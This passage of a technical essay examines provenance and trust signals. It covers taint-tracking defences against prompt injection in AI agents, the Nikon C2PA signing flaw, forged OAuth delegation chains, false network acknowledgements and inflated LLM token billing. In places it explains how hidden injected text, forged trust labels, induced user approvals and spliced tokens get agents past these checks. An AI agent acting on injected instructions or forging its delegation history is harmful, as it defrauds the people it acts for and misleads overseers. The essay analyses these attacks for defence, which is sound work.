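3. If the agent sends a result to another agent through the layer, the second agent's context becomes untrusted too.
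4. When an agent requests a critical action, such as sending email, the layer consults its own record and blocks the request if an untrusted source could have influenced it.

The agents receive only reference numbers for the labels, so they can't edit the record. Otherwise, a dishonest agent could attach a genuine "trusted" label from a harmless file to a request that came from the hidden text, and the label's signature would still verify. In the tests, a version of the defence that relied only on the labels agents presented allowed this attack. The full version blocked it by finding the hidden text in the context record.

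Yocam and colleagues tested 24 attacks, combining three ways of hiding text with eight ways of disguising its wording. Without a defence, all 24 led to the release of secret data. A keyword filter and a pattern-matching filter each missed 15. The new defence stopped all 24, but so did a simpler tracker with unsigned labels. Varying the wording does little to test the new defence, because it never reads the text. It should block a critical call after any extraction by a tool on its list, but the researchers acknowledge that it offers no protection if the extracting tool isn't on the list.

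The signature is useful when a label travels to a second system that can't consult the original record, because a dishonest agent on the way could otherwise change "untrusted" to "trusted". But anyone who can check an HMAC can also forge one, so organisations that don't trust each other would need digital signatures instead, though [a signed history can still be false](#).

Signing adds a negligible delay of about 17 millionths of a second per critical call. The bigger drawback is that the defence blocks legitimate work. Agents completed only 67% of legitimate tasks until the team added an audited way to clear particular sources, which raised the figure to 100%. Someone or something has to decide which sources to clear, and an attacker who can influence that decision can get past the defence.

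The method's published algorithm labels the output of any tool that isn't a decoder "trusted", unless one of the tool's inputs was untrusted. It wouldn't flag a forged approval written in plain text on a web page, so operators need to combine it with a defence that marks ordinary web content.

### Where the records run out

Rewording is a particular problem because compaction rewords everything. AGATE looks for 12 matching characters, and a summary of a supplier's page may repeat the page's false claim without any such match. The alternative, which the decoding defence uses, is to treat everything an agent produces after reading untrusted text as untrusted. This works however the text is reworded, as long as the harness also marks the summary as untrusted. But a buying agent that compares prices online reads untrusted pages before nearly every purchase, so nearly every payment would need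 special clearance.

The records also cover only what passes through the harness. If an agent decodes an instruction and paraphrases it to another agent through a channel the layer doesn't control, the second agent's context is still recorded as clean. Programs that an agent starts can also act later on their own. In one deployment, Zhang and colleagues observed an effect about 25 seconds after the tool reported finishing, and their system recorded no event for it.

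Even a complete record of where content came from can't show that the content is true. Sequeira and Iqbal concede that their system won't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks real but has the attacker's account number. The graph correctly shows that the number came from an invoice the chef asked the agent to pay. To find the fraud, the restaurant has to compare the number with one it got from the supplier separately.

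An attacker can also try to obtain a genuine approval. In the live tests of pi without the forged line, each of the five runs that reached compaction ended with the agent asking the user to approve the attacker's setup script. If the user agreed, AGATE would record a real approval, bound to the exact command and valid for 30 minutes, and the script would run. This would be an induced signal, and the problem would not be visible in any record of who approved the command. A record of where the command came from could help if the confirmation window displayed it. A developer who reads that the command came from a web page, and that the agent refused to run it ten minutes earlier, is more likely to refuse.

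## Valid signatures on false histories: camera credentials and delegation tokens

An agent's harness can trace text to its source only while the text stays within the harness's reach. When a photograph or a task passes from one organisation to another, a record of its history has to go with it, and each party signs the part it added. In 2025 a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign a picture it had never taken, which gave a false history a valid signature. A false history can also carry valid signatures when agents delegate work to each other, if someone combines genuine tokens that don't belong together.

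### How a photograph carries its history

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for recording how a file was made. The record, called a manifest, contains a hash of the image and statements about it, such as the time and the camera model. The camera or program that creates the file signs the manifest with a private key. A certificate identifies the key's owner, and C2PA keeps a list of approved certificate issuers that every checking program must recognise.

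Editing programs can add manifests of their own. Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of the fish market and a picture editor crops it. In simplified form, the file then contains:

```
manifest 1   "captured by camera 17"
             hash of the original image
             signature of camera 17

manifest 2   "cropped"
             hash of the cropped image
             hash of manifest 1
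             signature of the editing program
```

A reader's software checks both signatures and compares the cropped image with its hash. It also computes the hash of manifest 1 and compares it with the one stored in manifest 2. If someone has replaced manifest 1 with the record of another photograph, the hashes don't match.

Anyone can still delete the whole history. DOCMA's *Canon führt Authentizitätssystem für Pressefotografen ein* points out that the chain also breaks if somebody edits the picture outside the system, which can easily happen to an honest photographer. Nikon, for example, tells customers that neither its own apps nor the camera's editing functions can add entries. A missing history is therefore weak evidence of forgery.

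### The picture the camera never took

Nikon introduced C2PA signing for its Z6III camera in firmware version 2.00, released on 27 August 2025. Owners applied for a certificate through an online service, Nikon Imaging Cloud, and loaded it into the camera. The camera then signed each photograph when it was taken.

About a week later, Adam Horshack reported a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several exposures into one picture. The camera would accept an image it had not captured as one of the exposures and sign the result as its own photograph. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), Horshack had two of these cameras and had enabled C2PA on only one. He used that camera to sign a picture from the other that showed the words "Hacked by Horshack!".

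Later that month he had the camera sign a digital copy of an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. A public C2PA checker validated the picture, although its colours were wrong, which he blamed on his own unfinished software. His account is included in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*.

heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes the flaw as a way to bypass the authenticity check. The statement that the camera had captured the picture was false, but Horshack had not broken Nikon's cryptography. The camera's certificate was genuine, its key had stayed inside the camera, and the hash matched the image.

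The signature was an induced signal, but in this case the attacker also owned the camera that signed. A camera's signature is supposed to be convincing even if the photographer wants to lie, so the camera's software must not sign a false statement, whichever function the owner uses. Nikon could have met this requirement by leaving multiple exposures unsigned, or by stating in the manifest that the picture included an image from elsewhere.

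Even a camera without such a flaw will sign a photograph of a screen, and the record will be correct, since the camera did capture what was in front of it. Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service* reports that in December 2026 Sony opened its Camera Verify service to individual photographers. The service can confirm that the subject was a real three-dimensional object, which should catch a photographed screen, but a staged scene would pass.

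### Revoking the honest photographs too

Nikon confirmed the flaw on 4 September 2025. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) quotes the next day's notice, in which Nikon suspended the service without describing the problem. About two weeks later, Nikon emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the service launched. It wrote that credentials on existing photographs "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

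PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the first step, the suspension, only stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon Imaging Cloud, which would have removed the certificate, so a dishonest owner had good reason not to connect it.

Revoking those cameras' certificates protected only people whose software checked for revocation. The available checking tools could do this, but didn't by default. When Horshack forced the check, his signed forgeries failed. heise online's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites still accepted the false images after Nikon had switched off its own. These tools treated certificates as valid when they hadn't checked for revocation, and Nikon couldn't change them. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool,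 an open-source checker, to turn the revocation check on by default.

Where the check did run, it also rejected honest photographs. Someone who had photographed a real event on 30 August lost the same proof as someone who had signed a fake, because nothing in the manifests distinguished the two. Nikon was still right to revoke more than Horshack's certificate, because any other owner could have used the flaw without telling anybody. A newspaper that receives one of these pictures should treat it as a picture without credentials, and should not take the revocation as evidence that the photographer lied.

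### When a time-stamp can save a signature

According to C2PA, issuers can use trusted time-stamps to revoke only some of the signatures made with a certificate, so signatures on honest work can remain valid. A trusted time-stamp is a signed statement from an independent service that a particular signature existed at a given time.

Suppose a thief copies the key from a news photographer's camera on 10 September. The issuer revokes the certificate from that date, and every picture with an earlier time-stamp stays valid. The time-stamp can't come from the camera's own clock, because the thief could set the clock back to 1 September and sign a forgery. The clock may also be wrong, as Canon warns in a footnote about its signed capture times.

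The time-stamping service can't stamp a signature until it receives it. If a photographer takes a picture on 9 September in a place without a connection and uploads it on the 11th, the stamp comes too late to serve as proof, even though the picture is genuine.

Most C2PA cameras don't add these stamps, according to Camera Bits, which makes software for press photographers (PetaPixel, *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship*, 2026). Canon includes them in the system it began offering to news organisations in May 2026 (Canon, 2026).

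Time-stamps would have done little for Nikon's customers. They help when signatures were trustworthy up to a known date, but the Z6III had the flaw from the first day of the service, so there was no date before which Nikon could safely leave signatures valid.

Keeping old records valid also conflicts with withdrawing bad ones. In its security guidance for version 2.0 of the standard, C2PA writes that programs can validate manifests indefinitely, even after the signer's credentials expire or the issuer revokes them. A newspaper archive needs this, since certificates expire long before photographs stop being useful. But the false pictures from the Z6III were also signed while the certificate was good, so a program that checks only whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing would accept them, unless the issuer backdates the revocation to the launch.

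Nikon promised to announce on its website when the service would resume, but the service apparently remains suspended. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists the changes in the update released on 14 October 2026, more than 13 months after the suspension. The list covers lenses, menus and several faults, but not C2PA. In March 2026, Nikon's Australian website still advertised the service without mentioning the suspension.

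### How a token records who acted for whom

Delegated tasks need a history for much the same reason photographs do. When the buying agent orders fish, the wholesaler wants to know whose money the agent is spending and who asked it to place the order.

Many services use OAuth, a standard way for a program to get permission to act on someone's behalf. An authorisation server issues the program an access token, often a signed list of claims. RFC 8693, a standard from 2020, defines token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another that suits the next step. The program sends the server a subject token, which represents the person or program it wants to act for. It can also send an actor token, which identifies who will act.

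The standard distinguishes two results. With impersonation, the new token makes the agent indistinguishable from the person. With delegation, the token identifies both, and an "act" claim names the agent. If that agent delegates in turn, the server can put the earlier "act" claim inside the new one. The buying agent's token might contain:

```
{
  "sub":   "chef",
  "aud":   "orders.wholesaler.example",
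  "scope": "place-orders",
  "act": {
    "sub": "buying-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "kitchen-agent" }
  }
}
```

The subject ("sub") is the chef, and the audience ("aud") is the service that should accept the token. The outermost "act" claim names the current actor, the buying agent. The "act" claim nested inside it names the kitchen agent, which acted earlier. With five agents, the innermost claim would name the first to act.

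RFC 8693 requires the wholesaler to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when making access decisions. Earlier actors in the history are "informational only". This is a sensible precaution, because those agents haven't signed anything in the token. The authorisation server signs the whole list, and its signature is the wholesaler's only evidence that the kitchen agent was ever involved.

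### Two genuine tokens, one false chain

A server can issue a false list without being dishonest itself. Suppose the restaurant has three agents:

1. The chef allows the kitchen agent to place orders. The kitchen agent receives token A, which names the chef as subject and the kitchen agent as actor. It passes A to the buying agent with instructions to order fish.
2. Separately, the manager has the stock-taking agent count what is in the cold store. That agent receives token B, which identifies it.
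3. The stock-taking agent, which an attacker now controls, finds a copy of A in a log file. It sends the authorisation server A as the subject token and B as the actor token.
4. The server verifies both tokens. Both are genuine and neither has expired, so it issues a new token with the chef as subject, the stock-taking agent as current actor and the kitchen agent as earlier actor.

According to the new token, the chef authorised the kitchen agent, which delegated to the stock-taking agent, but that delegation never happened. The server could follow RFC 8693 fully and still issue this token, because the standard requires it to validate each token but not to establish that the two tokens come from the same delegation.

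If the wholesaler accepts orders from any agent that acts for the chef, the stock-taking agent can now buy fish. A wholesaler with a list of permitted agents would refuse, since the stock-taking agent is the current actor and isn't on the list. But the attacker can have the stock-taking agent pass the order to an honest courier agent that is on the list. The courier then becomes the current actor and the stock-taking agent moves into the history, which the standard forbids the wholesaler to take into account.

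The false history also misleads anyone who investigates afterwards. They would conclude that the kitchen agent had given an order to an agent that was only supposed to count stock, and they might shut down the kitchen agent.

RFC 8693 includes an optional defence, the "may_act" claim, which names who may become the next actor. If this claim in token A named the buying agent, a server that checked it would reject the stock-taking agent. The kitchen agent would have to choose its delegate before it got the token. The wholesaler would still have to trust that the server had checked the claim, because the finished token looks the same whether or not it did.

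### Binding each link to the one before

A stronger method has each party sign its own step, as C2PA does for edits. Let H be a hash function and Sign(*X*, *m*) a statement *m* with *X*'s signature. The fish order then produces three links:

L₁ = Sign(chef, {next: kitchen agent; task: fish, up to €500})

L₂ = Sign(kitchen agent, {H(L₁); next: buying agent; task: sea bass, up to €300})

L₃ = Sign(buying agent, {H(L₂); next: order server; task: 12 kg of sea bass for €280})

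The order server receives all three and checks that:

- every signature is valid;
- each signer is the party that the previous link named as next;
- each hash matches the previous link;
- each task falls within the previous task;
- the last link names the order server itself.

Suppose the stock-taking agent copies L₁ and L₂ and adds its own third link. The signature on that link is valid, and the agent can compute H(L₂) correctly. But L₂ names the buying agent as next, so the order server rejects the chain. The stock-taking agent could instead start from the manager's link to itself, but that link permits only counting stock.

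Including the hash H(L₁) in the second link prevents a different kind of joining. The kitchen agent might also work for a second restaurant, whose chef has signed a similar first link. Without the hash, the buying agent could attach L₂ to that chef's authorisation, and the second restaurant would pay for the fish. Every signature would be genuine, and every signer would be the party named in the previous link.

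A complete chain still needs a nonce and an expiry time, and the order server needs a trustworthy copy of each signer's public key. The wholesaler also learns from the chain how the restaurant organises its agents, which the restaurant may prefer to keep private.

Tasks are easy to compare only when they are precise. A program can confirm that €280 is less than €300, but it can't reliably decide whether "restock for the weekend" falls within "order fish". If a language model is used to decide, an attacker may be able to influence the answer through the wording of the task.

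A chain also doesn't show what else a signer has delegated. The kitchen agent could sign another €300 link to a second buying agent. Each chain would pass every check, although together they allow €600 of spending from a €500 budget. An order server that receives both chains can detect that they begin with the same L₁ and add up their limits. If the orders go to different wholesalers, neither wholesaler can see the total.

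### What current proposals bind

Two Internet-Drafts from March 2026 deal with parts of this problem. Both are individual proposals, and both versions expired that September.

*A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) describes how agents at different organisations could establish who is acting for whom. For example, a restaurant's agent would send its token to a gateway, which uses RFC 8693 to exchange it for a narrower one that a wholesaler accepts. The gateway and the wholesaler both check for revocation, and the system logs the result. Every credential must identify the agent separately from the person or organisation it acts for, which rules out impersonation.

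The draft also requires an agent to prove that it holds the private key for its credential. This would stop the stock-taking agent if the authorisation server demanded that proof for token A as well as token B, because a token copied from a log file doesn't include the key.

King and colleagues recommend a delegation history that others can verify cryptographically, and accept either "act" and "may_act" claims or chained credentials. Chained credentials are stronger because they can include a signature from each party that delegated, whereas with the claims the wholesaler relies on the authorisation server to have recorded the history correctly. The draft also recommends, but does not require, that gateways verify the chain. A developer could follow its mandatory rules, choose the "act" claim and still accept the false history in the example.

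Cao and Arango Gutierrez (2026), in *Agent Identity Protocol*, take the opposite approach and tie each token to a single tool call. The agent signs a token containing its own ID, the tool's name, a hash of the exact arguments, a 128-bit nonce and the time. A proxy in front of the tools looks up the agent's public key in a registry and checks the signature. It rejects tokens that are more than 300 seconds old or contain a nonce it has already seen.

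Cao and Arango Gutierrez note that permissions can build up across several delegations without a record of what anyone authorised. Their token can't supply that record because it has no field for the previous delegation. The registry lists one accountable person or organisation per agent. If the buying agent works for 40 restaurants, its signature shows which agent placed the order and who is accountable for the agent, but not which restaurant asked for the fish.

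The token also names the tool but not the server that offers it, and each proxy records only the nonces it has received itself. Suppose two wholesalers have a tool called "place_order" behind separate proxies, and both accept the buying agent. Someone who copies the token for one order could present it to the second proxy within five minutes, and the restaurant would receive the same sea bass order twice. Adding the server's name to the signed fields would prevent this.

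Key replacement is another weak point. The registry accepts a new public key for an agent if the request is authenticated with the current private key, so a thief who has that key can register a replacement. The proxies then reject the real agent's calls, which lets the thief halt the agent much as they could with a stolen stop key.

### What each signer can still get wrong

Even the fully bound chain depends on the honesty and judgement of everyone who signs it. L₂ proves that someone with the kitchen agent's key delegated a purchase of sea bass. If a web page had tricked the kitchen agent into delegating it, L₂ would look the same. The chef's limit of €500 would cap the loss, which is a good reason for people to sign narrow tasks at the start of a chain.

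A dishonest agent can also hide a delegation. The buying agent could let the stock-taking agent choose the supplier and the price, then sign L₃ itself. The chain would contain no trace of the stock-taking agent, just as the Z6III's manifest contained no trace of the imported image. The buying agent's signature would still tie it to the order. It could deny its part more easily with a nested "act" claim, because only the authorisation server signs that claim.

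If the wholesaler discovers the deception, it faces Nikon's problem on a smaller scale. Revoking the buying agent's key would invalidate the unfinished orders of all 40 restaurants, most of which are presumably honest. The wholesaler is in a better position than a newspaper with an old photograph, because it received each order directly and can use its own record of arrival times instead of someone else's time-stamp. If it knows that the agent was reliable until Tuesday, it can fill Monday's orders and ask each restaurant to confirm the later ones. If the agent may have been dishonest from the start, the wholesaler has to ask about every order.

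King and colleagues recommend credentials that last hours or days. A short lifetime limits how long a dishonest agent can keep signing, even if receivers forget to check for revocation. Agents can use such credentials because a wholesaler usually checks an order within seconds, whereas a reader may check a photograph years after the camera signed it.

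## Usage and quota figures reported by the party that gains from them

Usage figures often give an agent a reason to sign a false step in a delegation chain, because the party that counts usage is also paid or served according to the count. Internet engineers faced this problem long before AI services existed, when they had to decide how computers should share a network's capacity.

### Acknowledging packets that haven't arrived

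TCP, the protocol that has carried most internet traffic for decades, splits a file into packets. The receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive, and the sender limits how much data can be unacknowledged at once. The sender raises that limit as acknowledgements come in and cuts it when a packet goes missing, which usually means that a link on the route is full. If every sender follows these rules, each gets a roughly fair share of the link.

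In TCP, an acknowledgement is a kind of quota claim made by the receiver, which benefits from a faster transfer. Savage, Cardwell and colleagues (1999), in *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver*, showed that a web client could use false acknowledgements to make a standard sender transmit at whatever speed the client chose.

Suppose the sender allows ten unacknowledged packets, and each acknowledgement normally returns after 100 milliseconds. The sender then transmits about 100 packets a second. If the receiver sends each acknowledgement 50 milliseconds early, before the packet has arrived, the rate doubles to about 200. The sender also raises its limit sooner and does not detect lost packets. The receiver can request any missing pieces later. In tests over a real network, early acknowledgements could halve a file's download time.

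The attacks worked on senders that were following the standard, so they didn't depend on programming errors. Authentication would not have helped, because the false acknowledgements came from the real receiver.

Savage and colleagues proposed that the sender put a random nonce in each packet and that the receiver return the sum of all the nonces so far. If four packets contain 7, 2, 9 and 4, a receiver that has all of them can return 22, which the sender can check because it generated the nonces. A receiver missing the third packet can add the others to get 13, but it would have to guess the missing nonce to claim it had all four.

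### The congestion nonce

TCP's developers never adopted that change, but a smaller version of the idea became an experimental standard for Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN). ECN lets a router mark a packet instead of dropping it when a queue is building up. The receiver reports the mark, and the sender slows down. A receiver has a stronger incentive to hide a mark than a loss, because the marked packet has arrived and doesn't need to be sent again.

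*Robust Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) Signaling with Nonces* (Spring, Wetherall and Ely, 2003) relied on ECN having two codes that both meant "this packet supports ECN". The sender could pick one of the two at random for each packet, which gave every packet a secret bit. A router that marked a packet overwrote the code, erasing the bit. The receiver had to report whether the sum of the bits was odd or even.

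If the bits in four packets are 1, 0, 1 and 1, their sum is odd. When a router marks the third packet, the receiver can no longer tell whether the sum is odd or even. To hide the mark, the receiver has to guess, with a 50% chance of being wrong. If it hides ten marks on separate occasions, the chance that it guesses correctly every time is about 1 in 1,000.

Hardly anyone used the nonce. Black (2018), in *Relaxing Restrictions on Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) Experimentation*, cites a study of the top million web servers using 2014 data. None of the 581,711 servers tested over IPv4 sent both codes, a possible sign of the nonce. Four of the 17,028 tested over IPv6 did, but a faulty router could have caused that. By 2018 the IETF had moved the nonce to "Historic", the status it gives to abandoned standards. The IETF's *Change RFC 3540 … to Historic* (2017) records that the nonce "works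 as specified" but that new experiments needed the second code.

The nonce was optional, and both ends had to support it. Spring and colleagues also expected firewall developers to need time to accept the new pattern of codes. Incentives were probably a bigger obstacle to adoption. A receiver gained nothing by supporting a feature that could only expose its own cheating. A sender that refused receivers without the nonce would have turned away nearly all its users, and most of the benefit would have gone to strangers sharing the same links.

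One replacement avoids these problems because only the sender has to change. The IETF's *RFC 9331*, which assigns the freed code to a low-delay service, describes a spot check in which the sender occasionally marks a packet itself, as if a router had done so. An honest receiver reports the mark, so if no report comes back, the sender knows the receiver hid it.

### Gaps that catch a false acknowledgement

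QUIC, a newer protocol that is increasingly replacing TCP, encrypts its acknowledgements but still relies on the receiver to send accurate ones. Each packet has a number that the sender never reuses. The standard permits a server to skip numbers at random. A client that acknowledges packets before receiving them will then eventually acknowledge one that was never sent, and the server can close the connection.

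*MAY is not enough! QUIC servers SHOULD skip packet numbers* (Navarre and Bonaventure, 2025) tested 16 QUIC servers and found that 11 skipped no packet numbers, including those from Microsoft, Meta, Alibaba and Mozilla. Three didn't check whether they had sent the packets that a client acknowledged. Navarre and Bonaventure then attacked the 11 vulnerable servers over a link limited to 5 megabits per second. Microsoft's server sent up to 1.5 gigabits per second, 300 times what the link could carry, before closing the connection after about two seconds. In a careful test on a large commercial network, a client limited to 1 megabit per second drew up to 100 megabits per second.

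The attacker in these tests had no use for the data and wanted only to flood the network. A greedy client could use milder false acknowledgements to take capacity from others.

The defence was missing because the standard made it optional. The working group that wrote the standard had discussed the attack but couldn't agree to require the defence. Encryption made matters slightly worse because a firewall can't read encrypted acknowledgements. In the tests, the attacker's own traffic also looked normal.

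A server that skips packet numbers must decide how often to do so. More frequent gaps catch a cheating client sooner but make acknowledgements longer. In the researchers' patched server, the first gap caught the client only after 17 seconds. Cloudflare, which runs a large content network, ties the gaps to the sending rate. Its *Defending QUIC from acknowledgement-based DDoS attacks* (2025) gives a formula under which a connection allowed 100 packets in flight skips a number after roughly 70 to 220 packets, and one allowed 1,000 skips after roughly 520 to 2,020. Fast and slow connections therefore go about the same number of round trips between gaps. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and had repaired its network by 16 May 2025, five weeks after the researchers' report. The developers of Go's *quic* library also added skipped numbers.

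The fix spread much faster than the nonce had, presumably because each developer could add it alone and it protected that developer's own servers.

### Charging for tokens the model didn't use

In both TCP and QUIC, the party that doubts the report knows what it sent and can test whether the report is true. A customer of an AI service is in a weaker position because the provider runs the model, counts the tokens and sends the bill.

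*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that a provider can inflate the bill without changing the answer, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. If a model produces "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the provider can report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

The provider's profit on an answer, before fixed costs, is

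profit = price × tokens reported − cost of generating the answer − cost of cheating

The cost of generating an answer depends on the tokens the model really used, so reporting extra tokens raises the provider's profit as long as the cheating costs less than the extra revenue. Competition can make this worse. Suppose an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens and a dishonest one charges $8 for the same model but reports 25% more tokens. Both earn the same on each answer, but the dishonest one looks 20% cheaper and attracts the customers.

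One defence is to make the provider publish the probability the model gave each token. Many services use top-*p* sampling, which picks each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, such as 95%. If a reported token falls outside that set, the model can't have produced it, and the customer has grounds to dispute the bill.

Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that passes this test is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. But a cheat doesn't need the longest split. Their own method takes three steps:

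1. Take the tokens the model produced and split one of them in two, choosing the token with the highest number in the model's vocabulary, which is usually a long one.
2. Repeat this a fixed number of times.
3. Run the result through the model once to see whether every token passes the test. If so, report the longer version, and otherwise report the true one.

They tried it on answers to 600 prompts. With a small Llama model, the extra charge depended heavily on *p*:

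| Share *p* | Largest overcharge |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 11.2% |
| 0.95 | 1.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.28% |

At 0.99, the provider still gained more than 10.5% after paying for the extra run. The method worked only when the model's temperature, which sets how randomly it chooses tokens, was above 1.0. Such settings suit creative writing better than tasks such as ordering fish. A customer with many answers might also detect the odd splits statistically. Publishing the probabilities therefore appears to be quite a good defence at stricter settings if they are genuine. But the provider also supplies these probabilities, and a customer who can't run the model can't check them.

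Artola Velasco and colleagues prefer to remove the provider's motive to misreport. They prove that, when an answer's price is the sum of its token prices, the provider can gain from reporting a false split unless each token's price is the sum of fixed prices for its characters. The simplest such scheme charges the same for every character. If a model averages four characters per token, charging a quarter of a token's price per character makes "Damascus" cost the same as two tokens however the provider splits it. The customer can count the characters, so the provider doesn't need to report a token count.

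The provider's margin becomes less even, because its expenses still depend on tokens. It earns less on text with few characters per token and more on text with many. Setting the price from the average number of characters per token, as in this example, keeps the average margin about the same.

### Counting reasoning that the customer can't see

Customers can count characters only in the text they receive. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and most major providers hide this reasoning but bill it at the same rate as the answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* gives an example in which one call used 2,624 reasoning tokens for an answer of a few hundred.

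*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites one test of OpenAI's o3 model that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. Overstating the token count by 10% would have added more than $6,000 to the bill. The paper considers two ways to cheat. The provider can report a higher number, or it can pad the hidden reasoning with filler that takes little compute to generate and report the padded length.

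Their proposed audit uses a trusted third party that doesn't get to read the reasoning. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and computes a fingerprint of each token from two embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the token and of its block. It then combines the fingerprints into a hash tree. With four tokens, the tree looks like this:

```
             root = H(h12, h34)
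        h12 = H(h1, h2)    h34 = H(h3, h4)
        h1        h2       h3         h4
```

Here h1 is the hash of the first token's fingerprint, and so on. The provider gives the auditor the root, which commits the provider to all four fingerprints. To check token 3, the auditor asks for its fingerprint, h4 and h12, computes h3, h34 and the root, and compares this root with the one it already has. For a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, each check needs only 14 extra hashes.

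A provider that has inflated its token count has no fingerprints for the extra tokens, so it has to invent some before it commits. The second part of the audit looks for this padding. Two small neural networks score how well the sampled tokens fit their block and how well the block fits the answer. By default, the audit starts with 30% of the blocks and 10% of the tokens in each. If the scores are too low, it checks more blocks, and it flags the provider only if it has tried every block without a pass.

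In tests where researchers padded reasoning from the DeepSeek-R1 model, the audit detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts. The rate fell to 40.1% when only 10% of the tokens were forged. If a provider padded every answer by that much and a customer audited one answer in 100, the audit would flag about one in 250 padded answers on average.

A flag is also weaker evidence than a failed hash. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that genuine reasoning often wanders and includes failed attempts, so some of it may look like filler. They sensibly suggest responding to a flag by asking the provider to justify the charge by disclosing the reasoning.

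The more basic limit is that the provider computes the fingerprints itself. A matching root shows that it hasn't changed them since it committed to them, but not that the expensive model wrote the tokens they were computed from. A provider could have a cheaper model write relevant filler and build a valid tree from it. The audit also needs the provider's cooperation, which a dishonest provider won't give unless a large customer or a regulator insists.

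*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) estimates how long the reasoning should have been and compares that with the bill. This could expose large overstatements. But a model can reason for very different lengths on similar questions, and detecting 10% padding in a single answer would require an estimate accurate to within about 10%.

The researchers created the padding and false splits in these studies themselves, so the studies show only what a provider could do. The relay tests by Wu and colleagues are better evidence of real discrepancies, but they relied on sending the same input to the official service for comparison. Customers have no such comparison for hidden reasoning, so their most dependable protection is to limit the output tokens in each request, which caps the loss even when the reported count is false.

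### Waiting as long as the server says

Servers also report how much a client may still use. A server that is too busy, or that considers a client over its limit, can refuse a request and add a Retry-After field to the reply, with either a number of seconds or a date. A newer proposal lets servers warn clients before that happens. Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, an Internet-Draft, define one field for the server's general policy and another for the client's current position. A reply might contain:

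```
RateLimit-Policy: "default";q=100;w=60
RateLimit: "default";r=50;t=30
```

The policy allows 100 units every 60 seconds, and this client has 50 left for the next 30 seconds. If each request uses one unit, the client can infer that it should send fewer than two requests a second, but not that the server will accept them. *RateLimit Fields for HTTP* (Polli and Martinez, 2022), an earlier version of the draft, has a section headed "Remaining quota units are not granted requests". The server may be overloaded for other reasons, or other clients on the same account may use up the units first.

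A server can falsely claim that a quota is exhausted to keep a client waiting when an open refusal would prompt it to look elsewhere. Suppose the restaurant's buying agent asks a wholesaler's server for a price on Friday morning and receives "Retry-After: 86400", an instruction to wait a full day. If the agent obeys, it misses that day's market. A wholesaler that wanted to favour another restaurant could do this and claim that its server was overloaded. A relay that sells access to models could falsely report that a customer's quota is exhausted to push them towards a more expensive plan.

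A server that charges for each request can also profit by greatly overstating the remaining quota, if the client speeds up to use it.

TLS protects the reply, so an off-path attacker can't easily forge these fields as it once could forge the Kiss-o'-Death. The server itself can still falsify them, as can any gateway that reads and rewrites its replies. A September 2025 version of the draft, Polli's *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (2025), distinguishes an exceeded quota from temporarily reduced capacity and from abnormal usage. This helps a client react sensibly to an honest server, but a dishonest server can give whichever reason suits it.

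The draft sets no maximum wait that would suit every service, so the client needs its own. It might retry after ten minutes whatever the server announces, and double the wait after each further refusal. This limits the first delay from a false notice to ten minutes, and wastes only seven requests in 24 hours when an honest server has a daily quota. The client also needs a limit on its own request rate, so that a generous quota can't lead it to send requests faster than its task requires.

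The buying agent should also apply the wait only to the server that announced it. If the agent pauses all its work, one wholesaler can stop it from buying from the others. If the whole task has a deadline, the agent can turn to another supplier as soon as the announced wait would make the fish arrive too late.

### When a budget of 100 becomes 300

A quota figure can do harm even when everyone is honest. Suppose the buying agent has a budget of €100 and delegates to three sub-agents, which buy fish, vegetables and wine:

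1. The buying agent sends each sub-agent a signed message that €100 remains.
2. Each sub-agent checks the signature, the time and its own name in the message. Everything is correct, and €100 does remain.
3. Each finds something for €100 and buys it.

The restaurant has spent €300. Nobody forged or replayed a message, and each statement was true when the buying agent sent it. The mistake was to treat a report about a shared budget as permission to spend it. If each sub-agent had passed the figure to three more agents and those nine had done the buying, the total could have reached €900.

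The sub-agents could report each purchase so that the buying agent can send out new figures. This would make the figures more accurate, but they could still be wrong. If €60 remains and two sub-agents read that figure in the same second, each can spend €50. A dishonest sub-agent can also report €20 when it has spent €80, and the others will act on a figure that is €60 too high.

A ledger avoids this by recording promises as well as purchases. A sub-agent must reserve money before it spends any, and the ledger handles one request at a time. It grants a request only if

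spent + reserved + requested ≤ budget

With the same three sub-agents, the day might go like this:

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | €0 | €0 | €100 |
| Fish agent reserves €50 | €0 | €50 | €50 |
| Vegetable agent reserves €30 | €0 | €80 | €20 |
| Wine agent requests €40 and is refused | €0 | €80 | €20 |
| Fish agent pays €35 and releases the rest | €35 | €30 | €35 |
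| Wine agent reserves €30 | €35 | €60 | €5 |

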